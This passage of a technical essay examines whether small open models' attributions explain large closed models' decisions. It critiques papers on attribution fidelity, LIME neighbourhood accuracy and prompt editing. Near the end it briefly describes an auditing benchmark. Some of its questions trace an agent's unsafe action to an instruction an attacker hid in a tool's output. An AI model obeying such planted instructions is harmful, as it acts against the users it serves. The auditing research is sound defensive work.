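Some tests have more than two labels. In ANLI, the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RACE has reading-comprehension questions with four options. Chlenski and colleagues compute the log-odds for every pair of labels, which gives three numbers per prompt for ANLI and six for RACE. The constant cancels in each, as it does for "true" and "false".

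Each model now has a table with one row per prompt or deletion and one column per pair of labels. To compare two such tables *X* and *Y*, Chlenski and colleagues subtract each column's mean and compute the RV coefficient:

$$\operatorname{RV}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

Here *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*Y* contains the summed products of every column of *X* with every column of *Y*, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation when each table has one column, but its size isn't comparable with a squared correlation when there are several, so a value of .33 on RACE isn't evidence of less agreement than .45 on BoolQ.

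The RV coefficient also ignores which labels each column represents. If a surrogate had the target's log-odds but with options A and B swapped throughout, the coefficient would still be 1, because the swap only reorders columns and flips some signs. The share of identical answers would reveal the swap, so it makes sense to report it alongside the RV coefficient.

### When a label is missing from the list

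Chlenski and colleagues queried six models through APIs that returned the 19 most probable first tokens. Three of the six were large Llama models that the researchers treated as closed. If a model is almost certain of "true", all nine variants of "false" can fall outside the list, and the log-odds are then unknown. Across the six models, this affected 0.2% to 9.4% of label scores on BoolQ and 13.5% to 51.0% on ANLI. A shorter list, such as the eight tokens that xAI allows on its older models, would affect more scores.

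For tests with two labels, Chlenski and colleagues use a deletion only if both models return both labels before and after it. They also tried filling each missing value with a floor just beyond the most extreme value observed for that model. This lowered the median attribution fidelity from .404 to .165 between open and closed models, and from .521 to .133 between pairs of closed models. Prediction fidelity changed by at most .015.

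The drop is an artefact of the floor. When a label is missing, we can infer that the model is very confident, but not how much a deletion changed its confidence. Yet the floor assigns each such deletion the largest effect in the data. For GPT-4.1, it gave 15% of the segments attributions of plus or minus 59, although 99% of the observed attributions were no larger than 42. These invented values accounted for 81% of the variance in GPT-4.1's attributions. Because correlation depends heavily on extreme values, the score mostly reflected which labels were missing from the list.

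Leaving out the incomplete cases is clearly better, but it biases the sample. The typical comparison between an open and a closed model keeps 95% of the segments, while comparisons with GPT-4.1 keep only 75%. The excluded segments are the ones on which the closed model is most confident, so the published scores describe that model where it has some doubt. Pairs of open models, which have no missing labels, reach a median of .399, close to the .404 for pairs of an open and a closed model. This suggests that the exclusions have little effect on the scores, but the evidence is indirect because it involves different models.

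For ANLI and RACE, Chlenski and colleagues do fill in missing label scores, using a value slightly below the lowest they observed for the same model and benchmark. This is milder than the floor they rejected for BoolQ. A label that is missing both before and after a deletion gets the same value twice, so the value cancels out of the attribution. But a label that drops off the list only after the deletion still causes an artificial jump. Varying the fill-in value changed the fidelity scores but not the order of the different measures, so the scores for closed models on these two benchmarks are much less precise than those on BoolQ.

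When an API returns no log-probabilities, counts of repeated answers can replace them. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses such counts for a different problem, identifying the model that wrote a text. Estimating log-odds this way takes many replies. A model with log-odds of 4.0 answers "false" 1.8% of the time, and a batch of 100 replies has a 16% chance of containing no "false" at all, which leaves the log-odds undefined. With 1,000 replies before a deletion and 1,000 after it, the target's attribution of 5.0 for sentence 2 would have a standard error of about 0.25. The attribution of 0.2 for sentence 3 would have a standard error of 0.32, which is larger than the attribution itself. Log-odds of 30, such as GPT-4.1's, correspond to one contrary answer in ten trillion, which is too rare to measure by sampling in practice.

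Sampling can therefore show which sentence matters most when the effect is large, but not the fine gradations on which a correlation depends.

### Scoring free text

These calculations work because the answer is one token from a known set. Chlenski and colleagues limit their claims to such tasks and note that open-ended text, which is most of what people use language models for, would need new scoring functions. The calculations also don't work for a model that reasons before it answers, because its first token isn't the answer.

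The closest equivalent for free text keeps the model's original response *R* fixed and measures how much less probable it becomes when a piece of the input is missing. For a query *Q* and a context *C* made up of pieces *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, Liu and colleagues define the attribution of piece *i* as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \text{ without } s_i)$$

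The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Because this sum does not subtract the log-probability of a competing answer, the softmax normalizing constants do not cancel, and the attribution is no longer a movement along one direction.

*ContextCite* (2024) explains a response by fitting a linear formula to its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the whole response. These log-odds compare the response with all other possible responses combined. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same transformation, explaining that a sum of contributions can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For long responses, the result almost equals log *p*, because *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is very close to 1.

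Every version requires the API to report how probable a given text is under an altered prompt. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, that API returns log-probabilities for the output tokens, the ones the model has just generated. If part of the prompt is deleted, the model may well write something else, and the original response then has no score. A list of likely alternatives doesn't solve this, because a deletion can make the original words so improbable that only log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary would be sure to include them, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*.

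An open surrogate can score text it didn't write. Liu and colleagues give their small models the target's response and compute its probability under each altered context, so the small models don't have to generate anything and both sets of attributions are for the same text. To check whether the attributions match, they also needed the target's, and they used open targets with 70 and 72 billion parameters. If a closed target scores only its own output, a surrogate can still be used to explain a free-text answer, but there is no direct way to compute the explanation's attribution fidelity.

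When an API returns only text, the explanation can be computed by comparing texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer an altered prompt, and the number they explain is the similarity between the new answer and the original one. The similarity measures they tried include the angle between vectors representing the two texts, BERTScore (which matches the words of one text to those of the other by meaning), and the probability that one text implies the other. On two small open models, they compared the resulting explanations with ones computed from log-probabilities, and BERTScore came closest overall. A measure that relies on a separate summarisation model produced attributions whose cosine similarity to the log-probability ones was about 0.61 for news summaries and 0.78 for question answering, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Comparing texts therefore recovers a good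 part of the explanation, but how much depends on the task.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations better showed how the model had produced a summary, and more chose the explanations computed from BERTScore than those computed from log-probabilities. They take this as a sign that explanations may sometimes be just as good with text-only access. That reading is too generous. The participants couldn't observe how the model had produced the summary, so their votes are evidence that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful.

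A single pair of answers is also unreliable, because a model that samples its words will phrase the same advice differently from one run to the next. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, handle this as follows:

1. Draw *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the altered one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original answers, which shows how much the answers vary anyway.
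3. Compute the similarity of every original answer to every altered one.
4. Measure how far apart these two collections of similarities are. This distance is the effect size.
5. Shuffle all 2*k* answers between the two groups many times and recompute the distance. If few shuffles produce one as large as the observed distance, the change in the prompt probably changed the answers.

The shuffling reuses existing answers, so it needs no further queries. The test detects only differences that the similarity measure captures, and Rauba and colleagues note that a negative result doesn't mean the two sets of answers follow the same distribution.

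One could compute such an effect size for every sentence with each of two models and correlate the results to get a version of attribution fidelity for free text. It would be weaker than the log-odds version in two ways. An effect size is never negative, so it can't distinguish a sentence that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Each model would also be compared with its own original answer, so if the target recommends surgery and the surrogate recommends waiting, a sentence might affect both equally while pushing them towards different conclusions.

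In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) still describe attribution from text alone as largely unexplored. They train a network on prompts and the target's responses to recognise which sentences belong together, by teaching it to rate real combinations above ones with mismatched parts. A second, smaller network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that go with a chosen sentence of the response, and once trained it needs no more queries to the target. Rezaee and colleagues call the method observational because its scores can suggest that a prompt sentence caused part of the response, but don't measure the effect of removing that sentence.

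## Do models that give the same answers rely on the same parts of the text?

Chlenski and colleagues computed both fidelity scores for every pair among eleven models from four families. They ran five open models themselves: Qwen 2.5 in four sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B. They queried the other six through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Both scores stay the same when surrogate and target are swapped, so eleven models make 55 pairs. Of these, 30 pair a model they ran themselves with one they queried through an API, and the "open-to-closed" figures below cover all 30. In half of them the target is a Llama model whose weights are public, so only the other 15 have a closed target.

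The main experiment used the 3,270 BoolQ prompts and their 27,516 segments. Chlenski and colleagues then repeated it on RACE, WinoGrande and ANLI, which has three rounds of increasing difficulty. A WinoGrande item is a sentence with a gap, such as "Maria lent Ana an umbrella because ___ had a spare one", and the model picks one of two ways to fill it.

| Median over pairs | BoolQ | ANLI, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | WinoGrande | RACE |
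|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity, all pairs | .718 | .531 / .443 / .520 | .224 | .791 |
| Attribution fidelity, all pairs | .451 | .308 / .265 / .291 | .152 | .334 |
| Prediction fidelity, open-to-closed | .669 | .457 / .410 / .475 | .198 | .751 |
| Attribution fidelity, open-to-closed | .404 | .239 / .203 / .223 | .128 | .314 |

The ANLI and RACE columns contain RV coefficients, so their values can be compared within each column but not with the other columns. Attribution fidelity is lower than prediction fidelity in every column, and on BoolQ it is lower for all 55 pairs.

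The results outside BoolQ deserve less weight. In an earlier version of the paper, the order on RACE was reversed, with .462 for predictions and .524 for attributions. The RACE scores also depend on how one fills in missing labels. WinoGrande items are so short that deleting a sentence often removes most of the problem.

If someone guesses GPT-4o's attribution for each segment knowing only the average attribution, their guesses will have some typical error. A squared correlation of .404 means that this error shrinks by 1 − √(1 − .404), or 23%, if they also know the surrogate's attributions and the best-fitting line for converting them into GPT-4o's units. For predictions, the open-to-closed squared correlation is .669, and the same calculation gives 42%.

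### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Chlenski and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version, from the end of June 2026, that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates attribution fidelity". But in a second version, dated 24 November, they themselves identified a serious problem with the comparison. No other group seems to have published a replication or a critique by early December.

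The problem comes from pooling prompts with different correct answers. Suppose two models answer every BoolQ question correctly. Each has log-odds of about +8 when the correct answer is "true" and about −8 when it is "false", and half the prompts are of each kind. Around those averages, each model's log-odds vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3, and the two models' variations are unrelated. So the models share no view at all about which "true" questions are easy and which are hard. Their prediction fidelity is nevertheless

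$$\left(\frac{8^2}{8^2 + 3^2}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{64}{73}\right)^2 \approx .77$$

On a plot, the prompts form two distant clusters, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. A line through them fits well however the points are arranged within each one. The score is high because both models answer correctly.

Attributions don't get the same boost, because any lean toward one answer that remains after the deletion cancels out. The correct answer still affects whether a deletion raises or lowers the log-odds, but it no longer splits the data into two distant clusters.

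Chlenski and colleagues therefore recomputed both scores on subsets of the BoolQ prompts. These are medians over all pairs:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs (of 55) with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 | 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | .498 | .428 | 52 |
| Correct answer "false" | .407 | .429 | 19 |
| Both models correct | .883 | .586 | 55 |
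| Both correct, answer "true" | .214 | .559 | 3 |
| Both correct, answer "false" | .197 | .508 | 2 |

Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap between the two fidelity scores nearly closes. For open-to-closed pairs, the scores are .429 and .388 on "true" questions and .333 and .320 on "false" ones. Attribution fidelity stays close to its pooled values, so nearly all of the change is in prediction fidelity.

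The bottom half of the table shows how much the pooled score depends on the mixture of prompts. Leaving out every prompt that either model gets wrong raises prediction fidelity to .883, because it removes the points outside the two clusters. Separating "true" from "false" among the remaining prompts then lowers prediction fidelity to about .2, and attribution fidelity is now higher, at .51 to .56.

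Chlenski and colleagues selected only prompts on which the two models give the same answer. Prediction fidelity here therefore measures only whether the models are more confident on the same prompts, and on that they agree little. Selecting prompts by the models' own answers also cuts off part of the range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. For these reasons, the reversal does not show that models agree more about reasons than about answers.

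### What is left of the original claim

The first abstract used the word "overstates", which implied that the two scores share a scale and that the gap between .718 and .451 measures how much less the models agree on reasons than on answers. The second version uses "exceeds" instead, limits the claim to pooled prediction fidelity, and reports the reversal. It still states that models giving the same answer often do so for different reasons.

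Evidence that doesn't depend on prediction fidelity supports that statement. On the questions that an open and a closed model both correctly answer "true", their answers match on every prompt, but the median attribution fidelity is .533. Almost half of the variance in the closed model's attributions has no linear relation to the open model's. Inferring shared reasons from shared answers would often be wrong, as in the Ansel Bridge example.

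Researchers know this pattern from networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models of comparable accuracy that assign an input to the same class based on different evidence. Since networks that differ only in their random seeds can do this, it isn't surprising that Qwen and GPT-4o do too.

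In the abstract for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chlenski and colleagues called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring findings about a model's mechanism. The first full version of the paper dropped "necessary", and the abstract of the second version leaves out the whole sentence. "Insufficient" is well supported, but "necessary" is doubtful, at least for attributions, if it refers to graded agreement in log-odds. Two models could react identically to every deletion and still have unrelated log-odds if each had its own baseline preference for an answer on each passage that no deletion removed. The prompts that both models get right are a milder case of this, with prediction fidelity around .2 and attribution fidelity above .5.

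### Choosing among surrogates

Pooled prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose a surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the 55 pairs by pooled prediction fidelity and by attribution fidelity, and the two rankings correlate at .94.

The ranking probably works because the score pools "true" and "false" questions. A surrogate that misreads many passages gives wrong answers and also reacts to the wrong sentences. Each wrong answer puts a prompt far from the two clusters, so the pooled score falls quickly. Among questions with the same correct answer, the score depends more on small differences in confidence, which matter less for attributions.

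Qwen 2.5-0.5B, a weak model and an outlier in this study, cannot alone account for the rank correlation of .94. If its ten pairs took the last ten places in both rankings and the other 45 pairs were in random order, the expected correlation would be only about .45. To reach .94, the other pairs must also be in nearly the same order. The result still calls for caution because the 55 pairs come from just eleven models, each of which appears in ten pairs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 55 data points normally would.

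Measuring prediction fidelity takes one query per prompt, while measuring attribution fidelity on BoolQ takes more than eight further queries for the deletions. Someone with five candidate surrogates could compare them on predictions and measure attribution fidelity only for the one that ranks first. That measurement is still necessary because the ranking doesn't show whether the best surrogate's attribution fidelity is .8 or .3.

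### How much agreement would arise without reading the passage?

Two models' attributions can also agree for uninteresting reasons. Suppose both models answer "true" to one prompt and "false" to another. Deleting the question removes the grounds for either answer, so it tends to move both models' scores towards zero, lowering them on the first prompt and raising them on the second. The models' attributions for the question will then have the same sign on both prompts, regardless of what the passages contain.

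Chlenski and colleagues estimated this kind of agreement by keeping one model's attributions in place and randomly shuffling the other's among segments that share some property, such as being the first sentence of a passage. The shuffled attributions no longer match the segments' contents, so any remaining correlation must come from the shared property. They repeated the shuffle 100 times for each pair.

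Shuffling among all segments left a median of .000. Shuffling only among segments with the same role (instruction, passage or question) and the same position also left .000, because the direction of a deletion's effect depends on the answer. The median was .086 when the segments also had to come from prompts with the same correct answer. It rose to .175 when each model also had to have given the same answer on those prompts, and the highest value for any pair of models was .266.

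This floor of .175 is the squared correlation someone could reach by knowing a segment's role and both models' answers, without reading the text. It is almost two fifths of the observed .451. Nearly all of it comes from deleting the question, since the same shuffle leaves only .017 when the question segments are excluded.

The score for passage sentences alone is therefore the better measure of whether two models use the same evidence. Over all pairs it is .404 (by coincidence, the same as the open-to-closed score over all segments), with a floor of .017, and no pair has a floor above .033. For open-to-closed pairs, the passage score is .365, which is lower than the headline figure, but the structure of the prompt can account for very little of that .365.

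The floor also affects the interpretation of the .51 to .56 scores for prompts that both models answer correctly. Those scores include the question segments, so part of the agreement probably comes from the effect of removing the question rather than parts of the passage.

### How much agreement does noise allow?

A hosted model doesn't always return the same log-probabilities for the same prompt, so even a perfect surrogate could score below 1. To measure this shortfall, Chlenski and colleagues ran every model on the full set of BoolQ deletions five more times.

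They treat each measured attribution as the sum of a stable signal and independent noise. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model, then ρ is also the share of the variance that belongs to the signal. Noise in either model weakens the correlation between them, and the squared correlation can't exceed the product of the two shares:

$$F_{\text{attr}}(S, T) \leq \rho_S \, \rho_T$$

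The open models gave identical results each time, so their ρ is 1. GPT-4o had the noisiest attributions, with a ρ of .953, and GPT-4.1 came next with .958. That pair therefore has the lowest ceiling, .953 × .958, or .913, while the ceiling for GPT-4o and an open surrogate is .953. Dividing each pair's score by its own ceiling raises the median only from .451 to .455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

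The repeat runs also showed that the APIs' outputs had changed since the original run about two months earlier, although the model names had not. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returned identical outputs in all five repeats, but its attributions correlated at only .925 with those from the original run. For GPT-4o, the correlation was .891. Attribution fidelity for pairs involving Gemini was up to .058 higher in the repeats, while the median over all pairs barely changed, from .451 to .456. A fidelity score for a closed model therefore applies to the version the provider was running on a particular date, and may need to be measured again.

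Given this floor and ceiling, a median of .451 means that two models share a real but moderate sensitivity to the same parts of the prompt. On passage sentences, the typical open surrogate scores far above the floor, so it captures something about the evidence that the closed model uses. It also scores far below the ceiling, which reflects a difference between the models that repeated measurement would not remove. Results vary widely around this median across prompts and pairs. The moderate median also contrasts with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that attributions from a small model correlate highly with those from a larger model in the same family.

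### Deleting single words

Explanations of text often highlight words, as LIME's do, and models agree much less at the level of individual words. For the 10,000 single-word deletions that Chlenski and colleagues sampled from BoolQ, the median attribution fidelity was .168 over all pairs and .130 for open-to-closed pairs. By the guessing measure used above, a squared correlation of .130 reduces the typical error by only 7%.

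Noise can't explain the drop, because the drop is just as large between open models, which always return the same results. Their median fell from .399 for sentences to .165 for words.

A more likely reason is that deleting a word has a different effect from deleting a sentence. Deleting the sentence "The city closed it to cars in 2009" removes the closure from the bridge passage. Deleting only the word "closed" leaves the fragment "The city it to cars in 2009". One model might infer the missing verb and answer as before, while another might lose the fact entirely. Attributions would then reflect how each model handles damaged text as well as which evidence it uses. Chlenski and colleagues themselves warn that deletions can make inputs less like the text a model normally sees.

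*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for individual tokens. It compares 16 models from six families on 100 documents, using three gradient-based estimates of each token's influence. Gradients measure how strongly a small change to a token would affect the model. Two models' rankings of the tokens in the same document correlated at .63 by two of the estimates and at .48 by the third. A model's ranking correlated at .58 to .68 with the combined ranking of models from other families. When the rankings came from different documents, the correlation was about .03.

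These numbers are much higher than .168, partly because they are not squared. A correlation of .63 becomes .40 when squared. The two experiments also measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change that leaves the text intact, and the same tokens can have a strong overall influence in every model without pushing a particular answer in the same direction. So the same words in a document may well matter across models, even if different words made each model answer "true". The BoolQ result is more relevant to explaining a decision, because such an explanation has to identify the words that led to the answer.

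### Changing the instructions instead of the passage

Chlenski and colleagues also kept each question the same and replaced the system prompt, the general instructions that precede it. If two models work in similar ways, a new system prompt should shift their log-odds on the same questions and in the same direction.

The experiment went as follows:

1. Take 400 questions from the third round of ANLI and record every model's log-odds under the ordinary system prompt.
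2. Generate alternative system prompts with GEPA, an algorithm that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to feedback on a model's mistakes. One run, aimed at GPT-4.1, supplied ten prompts that differ from each other as much as possible.
3. Give all ten to all eleven models and record how far each question's log-odds move from their original value.
4. Correlate these shifts between every two models, and square the result.

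The mean squared correlation over all pairs was .092. It was .044 when all models shared the single prompt that performed best across them, and .069 when each model had its own GEPA-optimised prompt. Some groups scored higher than average, such as the larger Llama models, which reached .213 with the ten varied prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the highest prediction fidelity of any group, about .84, but their squared correlation was .095 with the ten prompts and .000 with the shared best one.

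Most of the difference between .092 and the .451 from BoolQ comes from the task. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from the same ANLI questions and scored the results in the same way, the median was only .145. Changing the instructions therefore produces somewhat less agreement than deleting sentences, but agreement on ANLI is poor with either method.

Prediction fidelity moved in the opposite direction, rising from .385 under the ordinary prompt to .480 under the ten alternatives. The models' log-odds became more alike even though their shifts had little in common. Chlenski and colleagues see this as another case of similar outputs with different causes. But the convergence itself can explain part of the difference in shifts, because models that start at different log-odds have to shift differently to reach similar ones. If one model has log-odds of 6 on a question and another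 has 2, and the new instructions bring both to 4, the models now agree perfectly, but one has moved down by 2 and the other up by 2. Low agreement on shifts is still a problem for predicting how a closed model will react to new instructions, but it is weaker evidence of different reasoning than it first appears.

When Chlenski and colleagues gave one model a prompt that GEPA had optimised for another, its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and about 90% of its answers were the same as with its ordinary prompt. A developer who tunes a prompt on an open model to improve a closed one should therefore expect little or no improvement.

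*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a separate study of wording, supports the same conclusion. It ranks adjectives by how much their presence in the prompt changes a model's responses, and compares the rankings across models. The rank correlation was .123 between Phi-3 and Llama 3-70B, and −.036 between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. The only sizeable correlation, .440, was between o3 and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI. An open model's ranking therefore gives almost no indication of which adjectives will sway a closed model from another family.

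## Why do other studies report that small models explain large ones well?

Chlenski and colleagues found a median attribution fidelity of about .4, which looks low next to the results of three other papers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, report that explanations from small models achieve over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed from GPT-4o itself. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, who developed AttriBoT, found correlations of up to .94 between the attributions of a small model and a large one. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, found that models with two to four billion parameters traced GPT-4.1's actions to their sources more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

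Each of the three papers uses its own measure. Only AttriBoT's is close to attribution fidelity, so only its result can contradict a squared correlation of .4.

### What "over 90% fidelity" counts

Liu, Yu and colleagues wanted to make LIME and a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP affordable for explaining expensive models. Both methods fit a linear formula to a model's outputs on altered inputs. Each explanation needs 1,000 altered copies of the input, so explaining 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries. The researchers send these queries to a cheap model instead of the target.

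They tested twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, two Llama 3.1 models and seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main tasks were judging the sentiment of 2,210 film-review sentences (from SST), answering 1,321 multiple-choice questions on five school subjects (from MMLU), and giving short free-text answers to 200 questions (from Natural Questions).

To score a surrogate's explanation, they fit the formula to the surrogate's outputs, use it to predict the target's answers on altered copies of the input, and count how often it is right. For a direct explanation, they fit the formula to the target's own outputs instead. With *g<sub>S</sub>* for the formula fitted to the surrogate and *f<sub>T</sub>* for the target, the score is

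$$\text{neighbourhood accuracy} = \Pr_{z \sim D(x)}\bigl[\,g_S(z) = f_T(z)\,\bigr]$$

where *D*(*x*) is the distribution of altered copies of the input *x*. This design has a real strength. It compares the explanation with the target, so the score includes the errors of both links, not just the first.

These are the LIME results with GPT-4o as the target and Qwen 2.5-7B as the surrogate:

| Dataset | Qwen's explanation | Direct explanation | Qwen's score as a share of the direct one |
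|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 89.6% | 91.7% | 98% |
| MMLU | 80.8% | 88.0% | 92% |
| Natural Questions | 89.4% | 97.7% | 92% |
| Large Movie Review | 70.9% | 78.4% | 90% |
| Fake News | 78.3% | 84.0% | 93% |
| Web Questions | 84.3% | 90.1% | 94% |

The "over 90%" refers to the last column, not to how often the explanation is right about GPT-4o. On MMLU, Qwen's explanation mispredicts GPT-4o's answer on 19% of the altered copies, compared with 12% for the direct explanation, so Qwen's makes 60% more errors.

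Even the 92% for MMLU is somewhat too high. Qwen's 80.8% covers only the questions that it and GPT-4o answer identically, because the method excludes the rest, while the direct score of 88.0% covers all questions. Averaging the five subject results from Liu, Yu and colleagues gives Qwen about 75.3% on all questions, or 86% of the direct score. Excluding the other questions is reasonable for someone who will use the surrogate only when the two answers match, but then the direct explanation should be scored on the same questions.

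### An explanation that always predicts "no change"

Suppose GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 85% of the altered copies. An explanation in which no word matters would always predict the original answer, so it would score 85%. It would beat Qwen's 80.8% and reach 97% of the direct explanation's score without containing any information about what GPT-4o relies on.

The 85% is invented, and the value of Qwen's explanation depends heavily on the real figure. If GPT-4o kept its answer on only 60% of the copies, the direct explanation would be 28 points better than the empty one and Qwen's would be 20.8 points better, which is 74% of the direct explanation's gain. At 75%, Qwen's explanation would achieve 45% of that gain, and at 85% it would be 4.2 points worse than the empty one. The measured scores, 80.8 for Qwen's explanation and 88.0 for the direct one, are compatible with all three figures.

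Liu, Yu and colleagues don't report this baseline in the paper or its appendix. But they released the models' outputs on the altered inputs, so anyone could calculate it without querying GPT-4o again.

Some of their detailed results suggest the base rate is a real problem, at least for Kernel SHAP. On the chemistry questions that both models answer identically, explanations from Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the twelve models, predict GPT-4o's answers with 73.4% accuracy. GPT-4o's own explanations score 71.4% over all chemistry questions, and ten of the eleven possible surrogates score higher than that. The margins of error are three to five points, so the differences between individual models mean little, and the surrogates' scores again cover different questions from GPT-4o's. Still, it would be odd if explanations fitted to a model with half a billion parameters reflected what GPT-4o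 relies on as well as explanations fitted to GPT-4o itself.

Over all chemistry questions, including those on which the models disagree, the small model's score drops to 51.2%. An explanation that always predicts "no change" would show the same pattern, because it does well when the surrogate starts from GPT-4o's answer and badly when the surrogate starts from a different one.

LIME separates the models better. On the chemistry questions with matching answers, the smallest Qwen scores 69.4% and the largest 80.0%, while GPT-4o's own explanations score 80.4% over all questions. Neighbourhood accuracy therefore seems to depend partly on the surrogate's quality, but without the baseline we can't tell how much of a given score comes from that quality.

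The base rate could also explain why scores differ by subject. GPT-4o's own LIME explanations score 96.8% on world history and 80.4% on chemistry, perhaps because removing words changes the answer to a chemistry question more often. That would lower the score of any explanation that mostly predicts "no change". Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that science questions often need precise calculation, so small differences in ability lead models to respond differently. But that doesn't explain the gap between these scores, because direct explanations involve only one model.

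### How 92% accuracy and a squared correlation of .08 can describe the same models

Even with a proper baseline, neighbourhood accuracy would still measure only whether the answer changes, whereas attribution fidelity compares how far each deletion moves the log-odds.

In the earlier worked example, the two models relied on different sentences of a three-sentence passage, and the squared correlation between their attributions was .06. If we add ten sentences that neither model responds to and then delete the thirteen sentences one at a time, the surrogate always answers "true". The target answers "false" when sentence 2 is missing and "true" the other twelve times. A perfect explanation of the surrogate would therefore predict the target's answer correctly in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%, even though the squared correlation is still only .08.

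The single wrong prediction concerns the sentence that the target relies on, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. In practice, LIME removes many words from each copy, so its copies probably change the answer more often than deleting a single sentence does. But whenever most alterations leave the answer unchanged, accuracy depends mostly on cases where there is little to explain.

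So "over 90% fidelity" doesn't contradict a squared correlation near .4. Both could be true of the same two models on the same questions.

### Using the explanations to edit prompts

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the surrogates' explanations are good enough to act on. These tests are more convincing because they measure the effect on GPT-4o's accuracy and include random deletion as a baseline.

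The first test involves shortening prompts. A prompt often contains several solved examples that show the model what to do, and the user pays for them every time the prompt is sent. Liu, Yu and colleagues used Kernel SHAP to estimate how important each example was, then removed the least important ones for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. They repeated this 15 times on each of eight tasks, with Qwen 2.5 models as surrogates.

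| Share of examples removed | Random | Surrogate's explanation | Direct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, chemistry | 29.0% | 41.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU, computer science | 35.6% | 43.0% | 50.2% |
| MMLU, microeconomics | 59.8% | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| MMLU, psychology | 61.0% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| MMLU, world history | 43.4% | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
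| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.3% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 54.3% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

On average, the surrogate's explanation achieves 91.3% of the direct explanation's result, but random deletion already achieves 76% because many of the examples are dispensable. The surrogate achieves about 65% of the direct explanation's improvement over random deletion, ranging from 51% on computer science to 86% on mathematics. This figure is better evidence than the 91.3% that the surrogate captures something about which examples GPT-4o's performance depends on. The surrogate's explanation also beat two specialised compression methods, AttnComp and LLMLingua, on every task.

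In the second test, Liu, Yu and colleagues added harmful examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%. They then removed every example with a negative score in the explanation, meaning that the example counted against the right answer.

| GPT-4o's accuracy after removal | Random | Surrogate's explanation | Direct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| HellaSwag | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
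| PIQA | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

In this test, the surrogate achieves 93% to 97% of the improvement over random deletion. The test also depends on the sign of the scores, which a squared correlation does not reflect.

The surrogate is much better at finding poisoned examples than dispensable ones, probably because an example that misleads GPT-4o also misleads most other models. A surrogate can therefore identify such an example without closely resembling GPT-4o. Whether GPT-4o would perform as well without a good example depends more on GPT-4o itself.

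Both tests also score whole examples, which are much larger than the words in a typical LIME explanation. The success with whole examples fits the results of Chlenski and colleagues, who found far more agreement on sentences than on single words. But it doesn't show that the surrogate's word-level explanations are equally reliable.

### Tracing an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to look up an order or cancel a flight. When an agent does something surprising, an auditor wants to know what earlier in the conversation led to it. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, most of them about GPT-4.1's actions.

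The task in this benchmark is to find the step in a conversation where the information or rule behind an agent's action originated. A typical conversation has 23 steps. The same action can raise several questions, so if an agent cancels a reservation, one question might be which company policy allowed it, and another might be where the agent got the reservation number. Other questions are about how an earlier failure carried over into a later action, or what led to an unsafe action (for example, an instruction that an attacker hid in a tool's output).

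Their method never queries GPT-4.1. It works as follows:

1. Write an alternative to the action that leaves out the part in question, such as going ahead without that particular reservation number.
2. Show a small open model the conversation and ask it to choose between the real action and the alternative.
3. Use gradients to measure how sensitive that choice is to each word of the conversation.
4. Give more weight to words that resemble the auditor's question, and combine the words' scores into a ranking of the steps.
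5. Repeat this with two other small models. If all three rank the same step first, accept it. Otherwise a fourth small model chooses among the steps that appear in anyone's top three.

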